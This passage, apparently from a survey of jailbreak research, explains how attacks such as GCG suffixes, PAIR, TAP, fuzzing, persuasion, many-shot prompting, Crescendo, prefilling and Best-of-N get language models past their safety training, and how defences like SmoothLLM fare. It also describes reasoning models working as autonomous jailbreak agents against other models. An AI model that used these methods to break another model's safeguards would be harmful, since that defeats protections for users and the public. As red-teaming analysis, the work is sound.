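*SmoothLLM* (2023) used another weakness of GCG suffixes: they stop working after small changes. Inserting random characters amounting to 10% of the suffix, or replacing a continuous stretch of the same size, reduced the attack success rate to below 1%.

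The defence makes several copies of each incoming prompt, randomly changes some characters in each copy, and sends them all to the model. It then checks whether most of the replies look jailbroken and returns one that matches the majority. A developer can add it to any model without retraining.

Voting makes the more common outcome even more likely. Suppose the defence makes 11 copies and the damaged suffix has a 20% chance of working on each. If the copies are independent, the chance that at least six are jailbroken is about 1.2%. But if the suffix has a 70% chance of working on each copy, the attacker wins the vote about 92% of the time, compared with 70% for a single damaged prompt.

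A jailbreak in plain English can still work with a fair number of typing errors. In Shen and colleagues' experiment on GPT-3.5, they even helped a jailbreak get past OpenAI's safeguards. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) reports that random character changes work well against GCG but give only moderate protection against readable attacks, and make the model worse at ordinary tasks. It proposes changes that keep the prompt's meaning, such as paraphrases. The developer also has to pay for a reply to every altered copy of the prompt.

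Perplexity filters and SmoothLLM both make the original GCG attack much harder, but the model still tends to continue a response that opens by agreeing. An attacker who finds another way to produce that opening can still exploit that tendency.

### How reliable is transfer?

Meade and colleagues questioned how far Zou and colleagues' results on other models generalise. They computed three new suffixes for each combination of Vicuna and Guanaco that Zou and colleagues had used, and tried them on 13 open models. For each model they measured how much the suffix raised the success rate over the plain request. The suffixes sometimes transferred to models such as MPT-7B-Chat, but the average increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β.

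The developers of these three models had all trained them for safety with human or machine preferences, using RLHF or a related method. Suffixes computed on such models didn't transfer reliably either, even between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Suffixes computed on the 13-billion version raised the success rate on that same model by an average of only four percentage points.

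Models trained only to imitate examples of safe answers were much easier to break. Meade and colleagues trained one by fine-tuning the pretrained Llama 2 on replies from its chat version. It gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of plain requests across five test sets, compared with 1.0% for Starling. GCG broke the imitation-trained model within a few steps, while Starling was much harder to break, so testing only plain requests would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

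The researchers stressed that their results don't contradict Zou and colleagues'. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They used a more varied set of requests, because 25 of the originals contained the word "bomb". They also had a separate model, Llama Guard, judge the replies, whereas the earlier study had searched for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) says that phrase searches of this kind significantly overestimate success.

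Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Meade and colleagues averaged over their suffixes and concluded that GCG doesn't reliably produce ones that work on most other models. They didn't claim that none exist. Zou and colleagues' highest figures treat an attack as successful if any of four attempts works, which is closer to the situation of an attacker who can keep trying. Both conclusions can be true, but Zou and colleagues' matters more to a developer whose model is under attack.

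Later research has examined what makes a suffix transfer. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the best predictor was how far the suffix pushed the model's internal activity away from the pattern associated with refusal. Adding a term to the GCG loss that rewards this push improved the attack on Llama 3.2. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) links a suffix's success across requests to its influence on the last few positions before the reply begins. These findings suggest that transfer is at least partly predictable and that attackers could deliberately search for suffixes that transfer.

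### Retests on newer models

In 2026, transfer still worked well on the oldest closed models. A suffix that *TAO-Attack* (2026) computed on Vicuna with an improved version of GCG succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two generations of Google's Gemini Flash were low. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reported success rates of only 15.5% on GPT-3.5 and 17% on GPT-4, using GCG attacks that had succeeded 9% of the time on Llama 2. The choice of source model therefore makes a large difference even for the same target.

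Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) trained a small network on 1,686 GCG suffixes from three open models to produce new ones in a fraction of a second. They tried many suffixes on each of 100 AdvBench requests, and at least one worked for 99% of the requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. These rates are evidence that some transfer persists, but they are a poor guide to how likely a single suffix is to work.

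*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argues that gibberish suffixes transfer poorly because they overfit the model the attacker computed them on. This fits the drop in transfer that Zou and colleagues saw late in their searches. But Lian and colleagues weren't neutral judges of GCG, because they were presenting a rival attack that keeps the prompt readable and aims for any opening to the model's reply that has the right meaning.

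Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested GCG for prompt injection against models including GPT-5, released in 2025. They hid computed instructions in the emails and documents that an AI agent reads while working, and counted a success only if the agent carried out the attacker's task. Attacks computed on small open models didn't transfer to GPT-5. Even on the open model Qwen3-4B, where the researchers could compute gradients, GCG succeeded only 24.1% of the time, compared with 45.2% for a method in which another language model writes the attack. They attributed this to GCG's search being unstable when run with a reasonable amount of computing.

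Outsiders can't easily tell why the newer closed models resist. Meade and colleagues had already pointed out that a company may have patched its model against these strings or added filters without announcing it. Another possible reason is that many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, so an agreeable opening to the answer is no longer the first thing they produce. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) notes that this reasoning can exceed 1,000 tokens, which makes it impractical to compute a suffix for the answer that follows, so the researchers aimed for an agreeable opening to the reasoning instead.

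Some newer open models also resist GCG when the attacker has their weights. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that suffixes computed directly on Llama-3-8B worked on 5% of requests, compared with 77% for a Mistral model, and attributes Llama's resistance to Meta's safety training. But a failed search may only mean the search was weak, as the researchers found in June 2023. Lian and colleagues cite work in which attacks combining random search with prompts adapted to the target were highly successful on Llama 3.

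Search methods also continue to improve. *Claudini* (2026) counts more than 30 methods derived from GCG and describes an experiment in which Claude, working as a research agent, wrote and tested new search algorithms. By version 82, its algorithms reached a tenth of the loss that existing methods reached with carefully tuned settings. In the ten-token example, cutting the loss from 2.2 to 0.22 would raise the probability of the agreeable opening from 11% to 80%. The new algorithms still need the target's weights.

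## Language models that write jailbreaks, from late 2023

An attacker without access to a model's weights can still read its replies, and a refusal often includes the reason. DAN's users relied on this in 2023, rewording the prompt after each refusal until a version worked. By the end of that year, researchers had built programs that used language models to do the rewording. These programs also sent the prompts, graded the replies and chose what to try next.

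### PAIR

The best-known of these programs is PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a grader scores the answer on whether it contains the requested content. If it doesn't, the attacker model gets the prompt, the answer and the score, and writes a new prompt.

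Suppose a museum has told its chatbot never to name a colour, and a tester wants it to give the colour of a ripe banana. The attacker model starts with a role-play in which the chatbot is a greengrocer describing fruit over the telephone. The chatbot replies that the bananas are soft and sweet but that it can't discuss their colour, and the grader marks this as a failure. The attacker model then writes that the chatbot accepted the role but recognised the forbidden question. Next, it writes a prompt asking the greengrocer to complete a delivery form with a box for every detail of the fruit. The chatbot writes "yellow" in one box, the grader marks a success, and the program saves the prompt.

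The attacker model receives all the earlier attempts, but the target receives only the newest prompt, so it can't detect repeated requests about the same topic from the same user.

Chao and colleagues wrote three versions of the attacker model's instructions, one each for role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority. Each version included sample prompts and explained why they might work. For each harmful request, the program ran 30 searches of up to three attempts, for a maximum of 90 queries. The researchers preferred many short searches because most successes came on the first or second attempt. In searches of more than 50 attempts, the attacker model tended to get stuck in a loop. PAIR's success therefore seems to come more from trying many different openings than from improving one of them.

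The 2024 revision of the paper tested PAIR on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection, using the open model Mixtral as the attacker. For comparison, it also tested ten of the most popular templates from Alex Albert's Jailbreak Chat.

| Target | PAIR | Queries per successful search | Average for the ten templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 56% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 17% |
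| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 33.0 | 20% |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 preview) | 48% | 23.7 | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 56.0 | 0% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | 0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | none succeeded | 0% |

The comparison with the templates favours PAIR because it had up to 90 attempts at each request. But even if no two templates had worked on the same request, ten templates with an average success rate of 3% could have worked on at most about 30% of the requests on GPT-4. PAIR, which writes new prompts, worked on 48%. By early 2024, the famous hand-written prompts had nearly stopped working on GPT-4.

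A successful PAIR search against Vicuna took 34 seconds on average and cost less than three cents. GCG, the gradient search from July 2023, took nearly two hours on a specialised processor.

Mixtral was the best attacker model, though not the largest. Its prompts got Vicuna to comply with 88% of the requests, compared with 78% when Vicuna itself was the attacker and 69% for GPT-3.5. Chao and colleagues suspected that safety training made GPT-3.5 less likely to write attacks, and it also failed more often to produce prompts in the format the program required.

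### Branching and pruning

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, December 2023) extended PAIR with a program called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In TAP, the attacker model writes four variations of each prompt instead of one. An evaluator model, GPT-4 in the main experiments, discards any variation that no longer asks for the original information. The program sends the rest to the target, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. The search ends if a reply scores 10. Otherwise, the program keeps up to ten of the highest-scoring prompts and starts another round from them.

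In the museum, the attacker model might turn its telephone role-play into a delivery form, a painter's shopping list, a French lesson and a recipe for banana bread. The evaluator discards the recipe because the chatbot could answer it without mentioning the colour. Suppose the chatbot refuses the French lesson, leaves the colour off the shopping list and writes "the usual" on the form. The form scores highest, but the program keeps all three prompts because it has room for ten. The attacker model writes four variations of each in the second round, and from then on the program starts to drop the lower-scoring prompts.

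With ten prompts, four variations of each and ten rounds, a search can make at most 400 queries, and most ended much sooner. Mehrotra and colleagues compared TAP with PAIR on 50 requests from AdvBench, using Vicuna-13B as the attacker for both.

| Target | TAP, rated by GPT-4 | TAP, rated by people | TAP, mean queries | PAIR, rated by GPT-4 | PAIR, rated by people | PAIR, mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
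| GPT-4 | 90% | 74% | 28.8 | 60% | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 76% | 22.5 | 44% | 58% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 88% | 16.2 | 78% | 62% | 40.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 42% | 116.2 | 24% | 22% | 55.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 0% | 60.0 |

GPT-4's scores determined both when each search stopped and the headline success rates, so the human ratings are safer to use. The raters didn't know which method had written each prompt. They still put TAP ahead, but its lead with GPT-4 as the target was 14 percentage points, compared with 30 by GPT-4's scoring. The query averages here include failed searches, which Chao and colleagues left out of theirs.

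Branching accounted for most of TAP's advantage. Without it, the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%, even though the researchers repeated the whole search up to 40 times to compensate. Removing only the check for off-topic prompts reduced the rate from 84% to 72% and more than doubled the number of queries. Without the check, irrelevant prompts could displace useful ones from the ten places.

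TAP also depended heavily on its evaluator, more than on the attacker model that wrote the prompts. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 as evaluator, the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell to 4%, because GPT-3.5 mistook failures for successes and ended the searches too early. A small open model that anyone could download was enough to write the prompts, even for attacks on the strongest models of the time.

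The researchers put the cost at under $3 per request for each closed model. That is still cheap, but TAP takes more work than the number of queries to the target suggests, because it also calls the attacker and the evaluator many times. Researchers were still extending the method in 2026. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes TAP as a form of beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each step.

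### Why the prompts pass filters and need no weights

Perplexity filters catch GCG's gibberish, but PAIR and TAP prompts are written by a language model, so their perplexity is low. Chao and colleagues set a filter's limit at the highest perplexity of any plain request in their collection. The filter reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. PAIR's success rate also fell slightly on GPT-4, from 48% to 40%, but it fell much further on GPT-3.5, from 51% to 17%.

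SmoothLLM, which adds random errors to several copies of the prompt, worked better, reducing PAIR's success rate to 39% on Vicuna and 25% on GPT-4. But the researchers ran PAIR against undefended models and then replayed its prompts against the defended ones. An attacker who ran PAIR directly against a defended model would also learn from its refusals, so these figures may overstate how well both defences work.

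GCG narrows its search with gradients, while an attacker model uses what it has learned from human writing, such as how a greengrocer talks or what goes on a delivery form, so it needs only the target's replies. As Mehrotra and colleagues pointed out, keeping a model's details secret gives a company no protection from this kind of attack.

Readable prompts also transferred fairly well. Prompts that PAIR had found on Vicuna worked on GPT-4 27% of the time, compared with 4% for GCG's suffixes, although GCG did slightly better on GPT-3.5. Chao and colleagues thought PAIR's prompts transferred because of their meaning, since models trained on similar text are likely to be vulnerable to the same story. Claude was again the exception, as only 2% of the prompts PAIR had found on GPT-4 worked on Claude Instant and none worked on Claude 2.1.

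A model that resists these attacks may still be vulnerable to others. Against Llama 2, TAP succeeded on 4% of the AdvBench requests and GCG on 54%. A developer who had tested Llama 2 only with TAP would have thought it much safer than it was against an attacker who had its weights. That conclusion depends on the test, though, because GCG succeeded on only 2% of the JailbreakBench requests against Llama 2.

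### Mutated prompts, personas and persuasion

PAIR and TAP search for a new prompt for every request. In *GPTFUZZER*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked for templates that would work with any request, as DAN had. They adapted their method from fuzzing, which tests software by automatically feeding it many altered inputs and recording which ones make it fail.

GPTFuzzer starts with human-written jailbreak templates, each with a placeholder for the forbidden question. It picks a template, alters it, tries the result on the target model and adds successful versions to its collection, which automates how DAN's users revised their prompt from one version to the next. When it chooses the next template, it balances those that have worked well against those it has rarely tried.

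Mehrotra and colleagues objected that the method needs successful jailbreaks to start from, but Yu and colleagues reported that a template that fails on the target can still succeed after mutation. A stronger objection is that a developer can recognise a template once it circulates. Yu and colleagues suggested two defences, a simple blacklist and further training on the templates. They thought the training would be expensive and could hardly cover all the undiscovered templates.

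*TurboFuzzLLM* (2025), a later version of the method, criticises GPTFuzzer for trying every new template on every question, which wastes queries when a template is plainly useless. The researchers also used the successful attacks as training data to strengthen a model's defences.

*AutoDAN*, a genetic algorithm unrelated to the gradient search of the same name, also varies whole prompts. It keeps a population of candidates, combines and alters the best ones, and repeats this over many generations. The prompts stay readable, and the search takes less computing than GCG. But Mehrotra and colleagues class it as a white-box attack, so unlike GPTFuzzer it can't search directly on GPT-4 or Claude. It also did poorly on Llama 2 when the model had a strong protective system prompt.

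Shah, Feuillade-Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, automated the role-play instead. Their method uses a model to write a character suited to each request, along with a prompt that steers the target into playing it. For the museum's chatbot, the character might be a paint-shop assistant who is proud of knowing every shade on the shelves. Because this character has a reason to answer, it fits the question better than DAN, which was used for every question and would simply "do anything".

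Social science was another source of variation. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, listed persuasion techniques that people use on each other and built a paraphrasing model that rewrites a plain request using any of them. According to *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), the list has 40 techniques in 13 groups. The techniques include appeals to evidence, authority and urgency. In a request to the museum's chatbot, the paraphrasing model might add that a respected art historian recommends naming the colour, or that the exhibit label goes to the printer in ten minutes.

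Zeng and colleagues were particularly interested in everyday users, who may persuade a model without thinking of it as an attack, as a child might when begging a chatbot for help with homework.

Chao and colleagues took their three strategies from this work and compared them on Vicuna. Role-play produced 82 of the 88 successful jailbreaks, while appeals to authority were usually the least effective. The comparison covered only one model, so it doesn't settle which strategy is best. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) tested prompts based on the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of persuasion, such as scarcity and social proof (the claim that others are already doing something). It found that models differ in which principles work on them. A tester who uses only one kind of appeal may therefore miss the one that works best on a particular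 model.

### Reasoning models as attackers

All these methods run the attacker model inside a program that someone has to design. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, removed most of that program. They used reasoning models, which write out a plan before they reply, and let them talk to the targets directly. A system prompt gave the attacker a harmful request and told it to get detailed instructions from the target within ten turns. The attacker opened with "Hi!" and had no further human help. Unlike in PAIR, the target saw the whole conversation, so the attacker could begin with harmless questions and lead up to the harmful request. The target didn't see the attacker's plans.

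The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each tried 70 harmful requests on nine targets. Three grading models scored every reply from 0 to 5. Only a 5, reserved for guidance that a layperson could follow, counted as a success, a stricter standard than many earlier studies used.

They reported an overall success rate of 97.14%, meaning that 68 of the 70 requests got a top score in at least one of the 36 combinations of attacker and target. If each conversation independently had only a 10% chance of success, at least one of the 36 would succeed about 98% of the time. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a single attacker would break a single model. The rates for individual targets, across all four attackers, are more informative.

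| Target | Requests with a top score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.43% |
| GPT-4o | 61.43% |
| o4-mini | 34.29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.86% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86% |

Claude 4 Sonnet gave top-scoring answers to two of the 70 requests. It refused in about half of its replies, while DeepSeek-V3 refused in 4%. That gap is far larger than the choice of grader is likely to explain. The two models came out within months of each other, so a developer could evidently train a model of that generation to resist this attack, at least for ten turns.

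The attackers' success rates varied just as widely. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87.14%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71.43% and Qwen3 on 12.86%. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, or misidentified its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue once it had obtained a harmful answer. Grok 3 Mini kept prompting the target for more detail.

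When the researchers sent the requests directly, even the weakest target gave a top-scoring answer only 4.28% of the time, so the conversations clearly made a difference. But the control gave each target one message per request, while the attackers had four conversations of up to ten turns, so some of the increase may come from more attempts. None of the attackers was an ordinary chat model, so it is also unclear how much their reasoning contributed.

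In their broadest claim, Hagendorff and colleagues warned of an "alignment regression", in which each more capable generation of models becomes better at breaking the safeguards of others. Four attackers are too few to establish such a trend, especially when one of them mostly failed. Less capable attackers have also succeeded. TAP worked with the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna as its attacker, and *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later updates, describes attackers of only a billion parameters that learned through reinforcement learning to jailbreak much larger models. Those attackers needed special training or a search program around them, however, and the study is more convincing in showing that a reasoning model can succeed without either.

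The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature Communications* in February 2026 with the same overall rate.

### What the programs kept from the hand-written prompts

Most of the ideas came from people. The reasoning models' system prompt listed role-play, flattery, fictional scenarios and false claims of authority, all familiar from 2023 or earlier. The models used flattery or friendly conversation in 84.75% of cases and an educational or research setting in 68.56%, though these figures don't show how well the tactics worked. Hagendorff and colleagues saw little creativity beyond the tactics listed in the prompt.

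The human examples mattered less as the search improved. Removing them from PAIR's instructions reduced its success rate on Vicuna from 93% to 76%. Removing TAP's detailed examples reduced its success rate on GPT-4 Turbo only from 84% to 82%, though it then needed about 50% more queries.

Automation made tests repeatable. A developer can run the same program with the same requests on every new version of a model, whereas nobody could repeat the efforts of DAN users on a forum in this way. The results still vary, because the attacker model samples its prompts at random and the target model may change. PAIR's standard set-up jailbroke Vicuna on 88% of requests in one of Chao and colleagues' experiments and 93% in another. A difference of a few points between two versions of a model therefore means very little without repeated runs.

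The programs also had a stated query limit. Without one, a report that GPT-4 resisted an attack is hard to interpret, because readers don't know how long the attacker tried. Others can check a report that GPT-4 resisted 90 queries on 52 of 100 requests, but it doesn't show whether a longer attack would have succeeded. TAP used an average of 116 queries per request on Claude 3 Opus, so a test that stopped at 90 would have missed some of the jailbreaks it found.

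Finally, the person running the attack needed less skill. With PAIR, someone who has the code and access to the models only has to supply the request. Hagendorff and colleagues described jailbreaking with a reasoning model as "accessible to non-experts", which is plausible, since their method needs only one system prompt. But they refined that prompt through extensive testing and didn't try the method with non-experts. They also couldn't check whether all the instructions the targets gave were correct, and a novice would be even less able to judge.

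## Long prompts, long conversations and repeated attempts, from 2024

At the start of 2023, a typical context window held about 4,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long essay. By the spring of 2024, some models could take in a million or more, enough for several novels, which made room for attack prompts too long for earlier models. Other attacks published that year used ordinary conversation or sent one request thousands of times.

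### Hundreds of invented dialogues

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, April 2024) described an attack that fills the context window with examples of bad behaviour. The attacker writes a long script in which an assistant answers one forbidden question after another, adds the real question at the end, and sends it all as a single prompt. A reader attacking the bookseller's assistant could invent 200 exchanges that give away the endings of other novels, then ask who the murderer is in this one.

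The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, had a model without harmlessness training write the examples. The attack had no effect on Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256. The success rate on requests about subjects such as weapons and disinformation was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. The attack also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral 7B, a small open model.

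The examples didn't have to be on the same topic as the final question. A varied set with no examples about deception still got Claude to answer questions about deception, but a set only about discrimination failed. An attacker seeking dangerous knowledge can therefore write the examples without already having any of it.

The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without changing its weights. Customers use this ability when they show a model a few finished forms and ask it to complete the next one. Anil and colleagues found that as the number of examples grew, performance on harmless tasks, including trivia and logic questions, improved along the same kind of curve as the jailbreak's effectiveness. This is indirect evidence that both depend on the same mechanism.

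### Why training moved the curve without flattening it

The curve is a power law. For $n$ examples, the researchers fitted

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})\big] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left side measures how improbable a given harmful answer is, averaged over many questions, and is zero when the model is certain to give that answer. $C$ sets the starting level, $\alpha$ sets how quickly adding examples helps the attacker, and $K$ is the curve's lower limit.

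If $C$ is 10, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $K$ is zero, the harmful answer to a single yes-or-no question has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 with one example. With 100 examples, the right side falls to 1 and the probability rises to 37%. With 400 examples, the probability is 61%.

If safety training doubles $C$ to 20, the attacker can still reach 37% by using 400 examples instead of 100. A developer who tested only short prompts would think the problem solved, because the probability with one example falls to about 1 in 485 million. Training that lowered $\alpha$ to 0.05 and left $C$ at 10 would protect the model much better, because 100 examples would then give a probability of only about 1 in 2,800.

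In Anil and colleagues' experiments, safety training raised $C$ and left $\alpha$ almost unchanged, whether it was ordinary supervised training, reinforcement learning, or training on attack prompts with up to ten examples each. The models then refused short versions of the attack but still learned from longer ones. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a blog post about the research, said that such training "merely delayed the jailbreak". *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same kind of power law in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

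If the attack uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning, a developer may find it hard to remove the vulnerability without damaging in-context learning. Anil and colleagues left open whether a different kind of training could do this. They also found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a higher $\alpha$, so the attack needed fewer examples on the more capable models.

Anthropic had more success changing the prompt before it reached the model. Adding warnings before and after the user's text reduced the success rate of a 205-example attack on deception questions from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals reduced it only to 54%. The researchers had yet to measure how the warnings would affect ordinary use. A filter that looks for repeated "user" and "assistant" labels would be easy to evade, since swapping or translating the labels left $\alpha$ about the same and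 seemed to make the attack more effective.

Limiting the context window would also stop the attack, but it would prevent everyone from using long inputs. The basic version works only through an API, because the ChatGPT and Claude websites don't let users insert invented earlier turns. Anthropic briefed other developers before publishing. It argued that others would probably discover such a simple attack soon, and that models weren't yet capable enough to make it catastrophic.

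### Crescendo

An attacker can also get the model itself to write the text that leads up to the harmful answer. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) called this method Crescendo. The attacker opens with a harmless question related to the goal, then asks for a little more at each turn, usually by referring to something in the model's last reply.

A reader might ask the bookseller's assistant which characters had a grudge against the victim. The assistant lists four. The reader asks for more about the third, then how her week went, and finally for a diary entry about the evening she seems to most want to forget. An input classifier that checks each message for questions about the ending would block none of these messages, because none mentions a murder or an ending. The incriminating details are all in the assistant's replies, so a safeguard has to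 check those replies or the conversation as a whole to catch the attack.

Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft measured how earlier turns in a conversation affected Llama 2 70B's replies. In a three-step conversation, they asked for a short history of English swearing, then a history of one swear word, then a paragraph "using it". They compared the probabilities that the reply would begin with "Sure" or with "I", as in "I cannot".

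| Conversation | Probability of compliance at the last step |
|---|---|
| History of the word, with nothing before it | 36.2% |
| History of swearing, then history of the word | 99.99% |
| History of the word, then the paragraph | 17.3% |
| All three steps | 99.9% |
| All three steps, but the last one names the word | Under 1% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the user wrote "it" or identified the word. Llama 2 used the word when its own reply had introduced it, but almost never when the user had introduced it. This is one example on one model, and the first word of a reply is only a rough measure of compliance. Still, few experiments isolate the effect of earlier turns this well.

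The researchers first ran Crescendo by hand on ten tasks, with at most four attempts at each. It succeeded on every task with ChatGPT, Claude 2, Claude 3 and two Llama models, and failed on one task with Gemini Ultra. On two tasks, Gemini Pro wrote the forbidden text, but a filter on Google's chat service removed it.

They then automated the attack, using GPT-4 to write the questions and grade the answers. If the target refused a question, the program deleted both the question and the refusal from the conversation and tried another question. The table compares this program with two other attacks on 50 AdvBench tasks, each run ten times.

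| Attack | GPT-4, average run | GPT-4, at least one of ten runs | Gemini Pro, average run | Gemini Pro, at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| Many-shot | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |

The many-shot attack was at a disadvantage in this comparison because its code wasn't public, so the researchers rebuilt it with 100 examples from another dataset. Crescendo's lead over PAIR is better evidence that a continuing conversation helps, because PAIR doesn't show the target its earlier attempts.

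Russinovich and colleagues pointed out that existing benchmarks tested only single prompts. A fixed list of conversations wouldn't test for the attack very well, since each question depends on the target's last answer, so they released their program for developers to use instead. They had reported the attack to the affected companies three months before publishing, and one company worked with them to improve its filters.

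### Attacks adapted to each model

Developers may also overestimate a model's safety if they test every model with the same attacks. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) chose a method for each model based on how it was trained and what its API allowed.

They started with a prompt template that combined prefix injection with refusal suppression. On models whose API revealed the probabilities of likely next tokens, they added a suffix of 25 tokens and improved it by random search. The program changed a few neighbouring tokens and kept the change if it made "Sure" more likely as the first word of the reply. This method has the same goal as GCG but needs no gradients. They saved time on difficult requests by starting the search from a suffix that had worked on an easier one.

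Anthropic's API didn't reveal these probabilities, but it let users write the start of Claude's reply (prefilling), so the researchers began it with an agreeable sentence. They also tried suffixes computed on GPT-4. The table gives success rates on 50 AdvBench requests.

| Model | Standard template (with a GPT-4 suffix for Claude) | Best attack adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | Not needed |
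| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 100% |

GPT-4o looked completely safe when tested with the standard template, but a template rewritten for it succeeded on 72% of the requests, and random search raised this to 100%. R2D2, an open model trained specifically to resist GCG, had a similar weakness. GCG had succeeded against it only 6% of the time in an earlier test, but a prompt containing a harmful example to imitate succeeded 90% of the time.

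These rates count an attack as successful if GPT-4, acting as the grader, gave an answer 10 out of 10, and attackers could restart several times. Andriushchenko and colleagues used up to 100 restarts against Claude 2.1 and noticed that GPT-4 wrongly counted some of Claude's replies as successes, so the true rate for that model is probably lower. They also warned that a perfect score doesn't guarantee an answer would be useful to a criminal.

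No single method worked well on every model, so they recommended testing with both fixed and adapted attacks. Their results also show that API features, such as prefilling or visible probabilities, can affect a model's safety as much as its training does.

### Ten thousand versions of one request

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that needs almost no design. A program makes random changes to how a request is written, such as scrambling letters within words, changing capitals and adding typing errors. It sends the altered request to the target model, has GPT-4o grade the reply, and repeats until the target model complies or the program reaches its limit of $N$ tries.

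The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public test collection, and checked the successes by hand. With 10,000 tries per request, the program jailbroke GPT-4o on 89% of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 78% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50%. Sending each request once, unaltered, worked 0.6% of the time on Claude and never on Gemini. A hundred tries were enough for 50% of the requests on GPT-4o, at a total cost of $9, and for 41% on Claude.

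The method also works on images and speech. The program varied the font, size and position of requests written in pictures, and the speed, pitch and background noise of spoken ones. With 7,200 tries, it succeeded on 56% of requests through GPT-4o's image input and about 71% through its voice interface.

These results depend heavily on chance. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful text prompts again, the model gave a harmful answer only about 30% of the time. They found no pattern in which changes worked on which requests. Still, over 500 tries, altered text prompts drew harmful answers to between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as plain text did, depending on the model. The researchers think this is because altered inputs produce a wider range of replies than repeated sampling of the same prompt.

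On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a many-shot prompt of 100 invented dialogues had a success rate of only 6.3% by itself. Adding it to Best-of-N reduced the number of tries needed to succeed on 74% of the requests from about 6,000 to 274.

### Why repeated attempts follow a power law

If each try has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $N$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

With a 1% chance per try, this gives 63% after 100 tries and over 99.9% after 1,000. But the measured rates rise much more slowly. GPT-4o complied with 50% of the requests within 100 tries. If all requests were equally difficult, it would have complied with about 99.9% within 1,000 tries, but it complied with only 89% within 10,000. The Crescendo comparison shows the same pattern. PAIR succeeded in 40% of its runs on GPT-4. If the tasks were equally difficult and the runs independent, at least one of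 ten runs would have succeeded on more than 99% of the tasks, but the measured figure was 76%.

This happens because some requests are much harder than others. The easy ones succeed early, so later tries go only to the harder ones. For example, half of the requests might have a 10% chance of success per try, a quarter 1%, an eighth 0.1%, and so on.

| Tries per request | Unlocked if every request has a 1% chance | Unlocked in the mixed set | Still refused in the mixed set |
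|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 35% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 67% | 33% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 84% | 16% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 92% | 8% |

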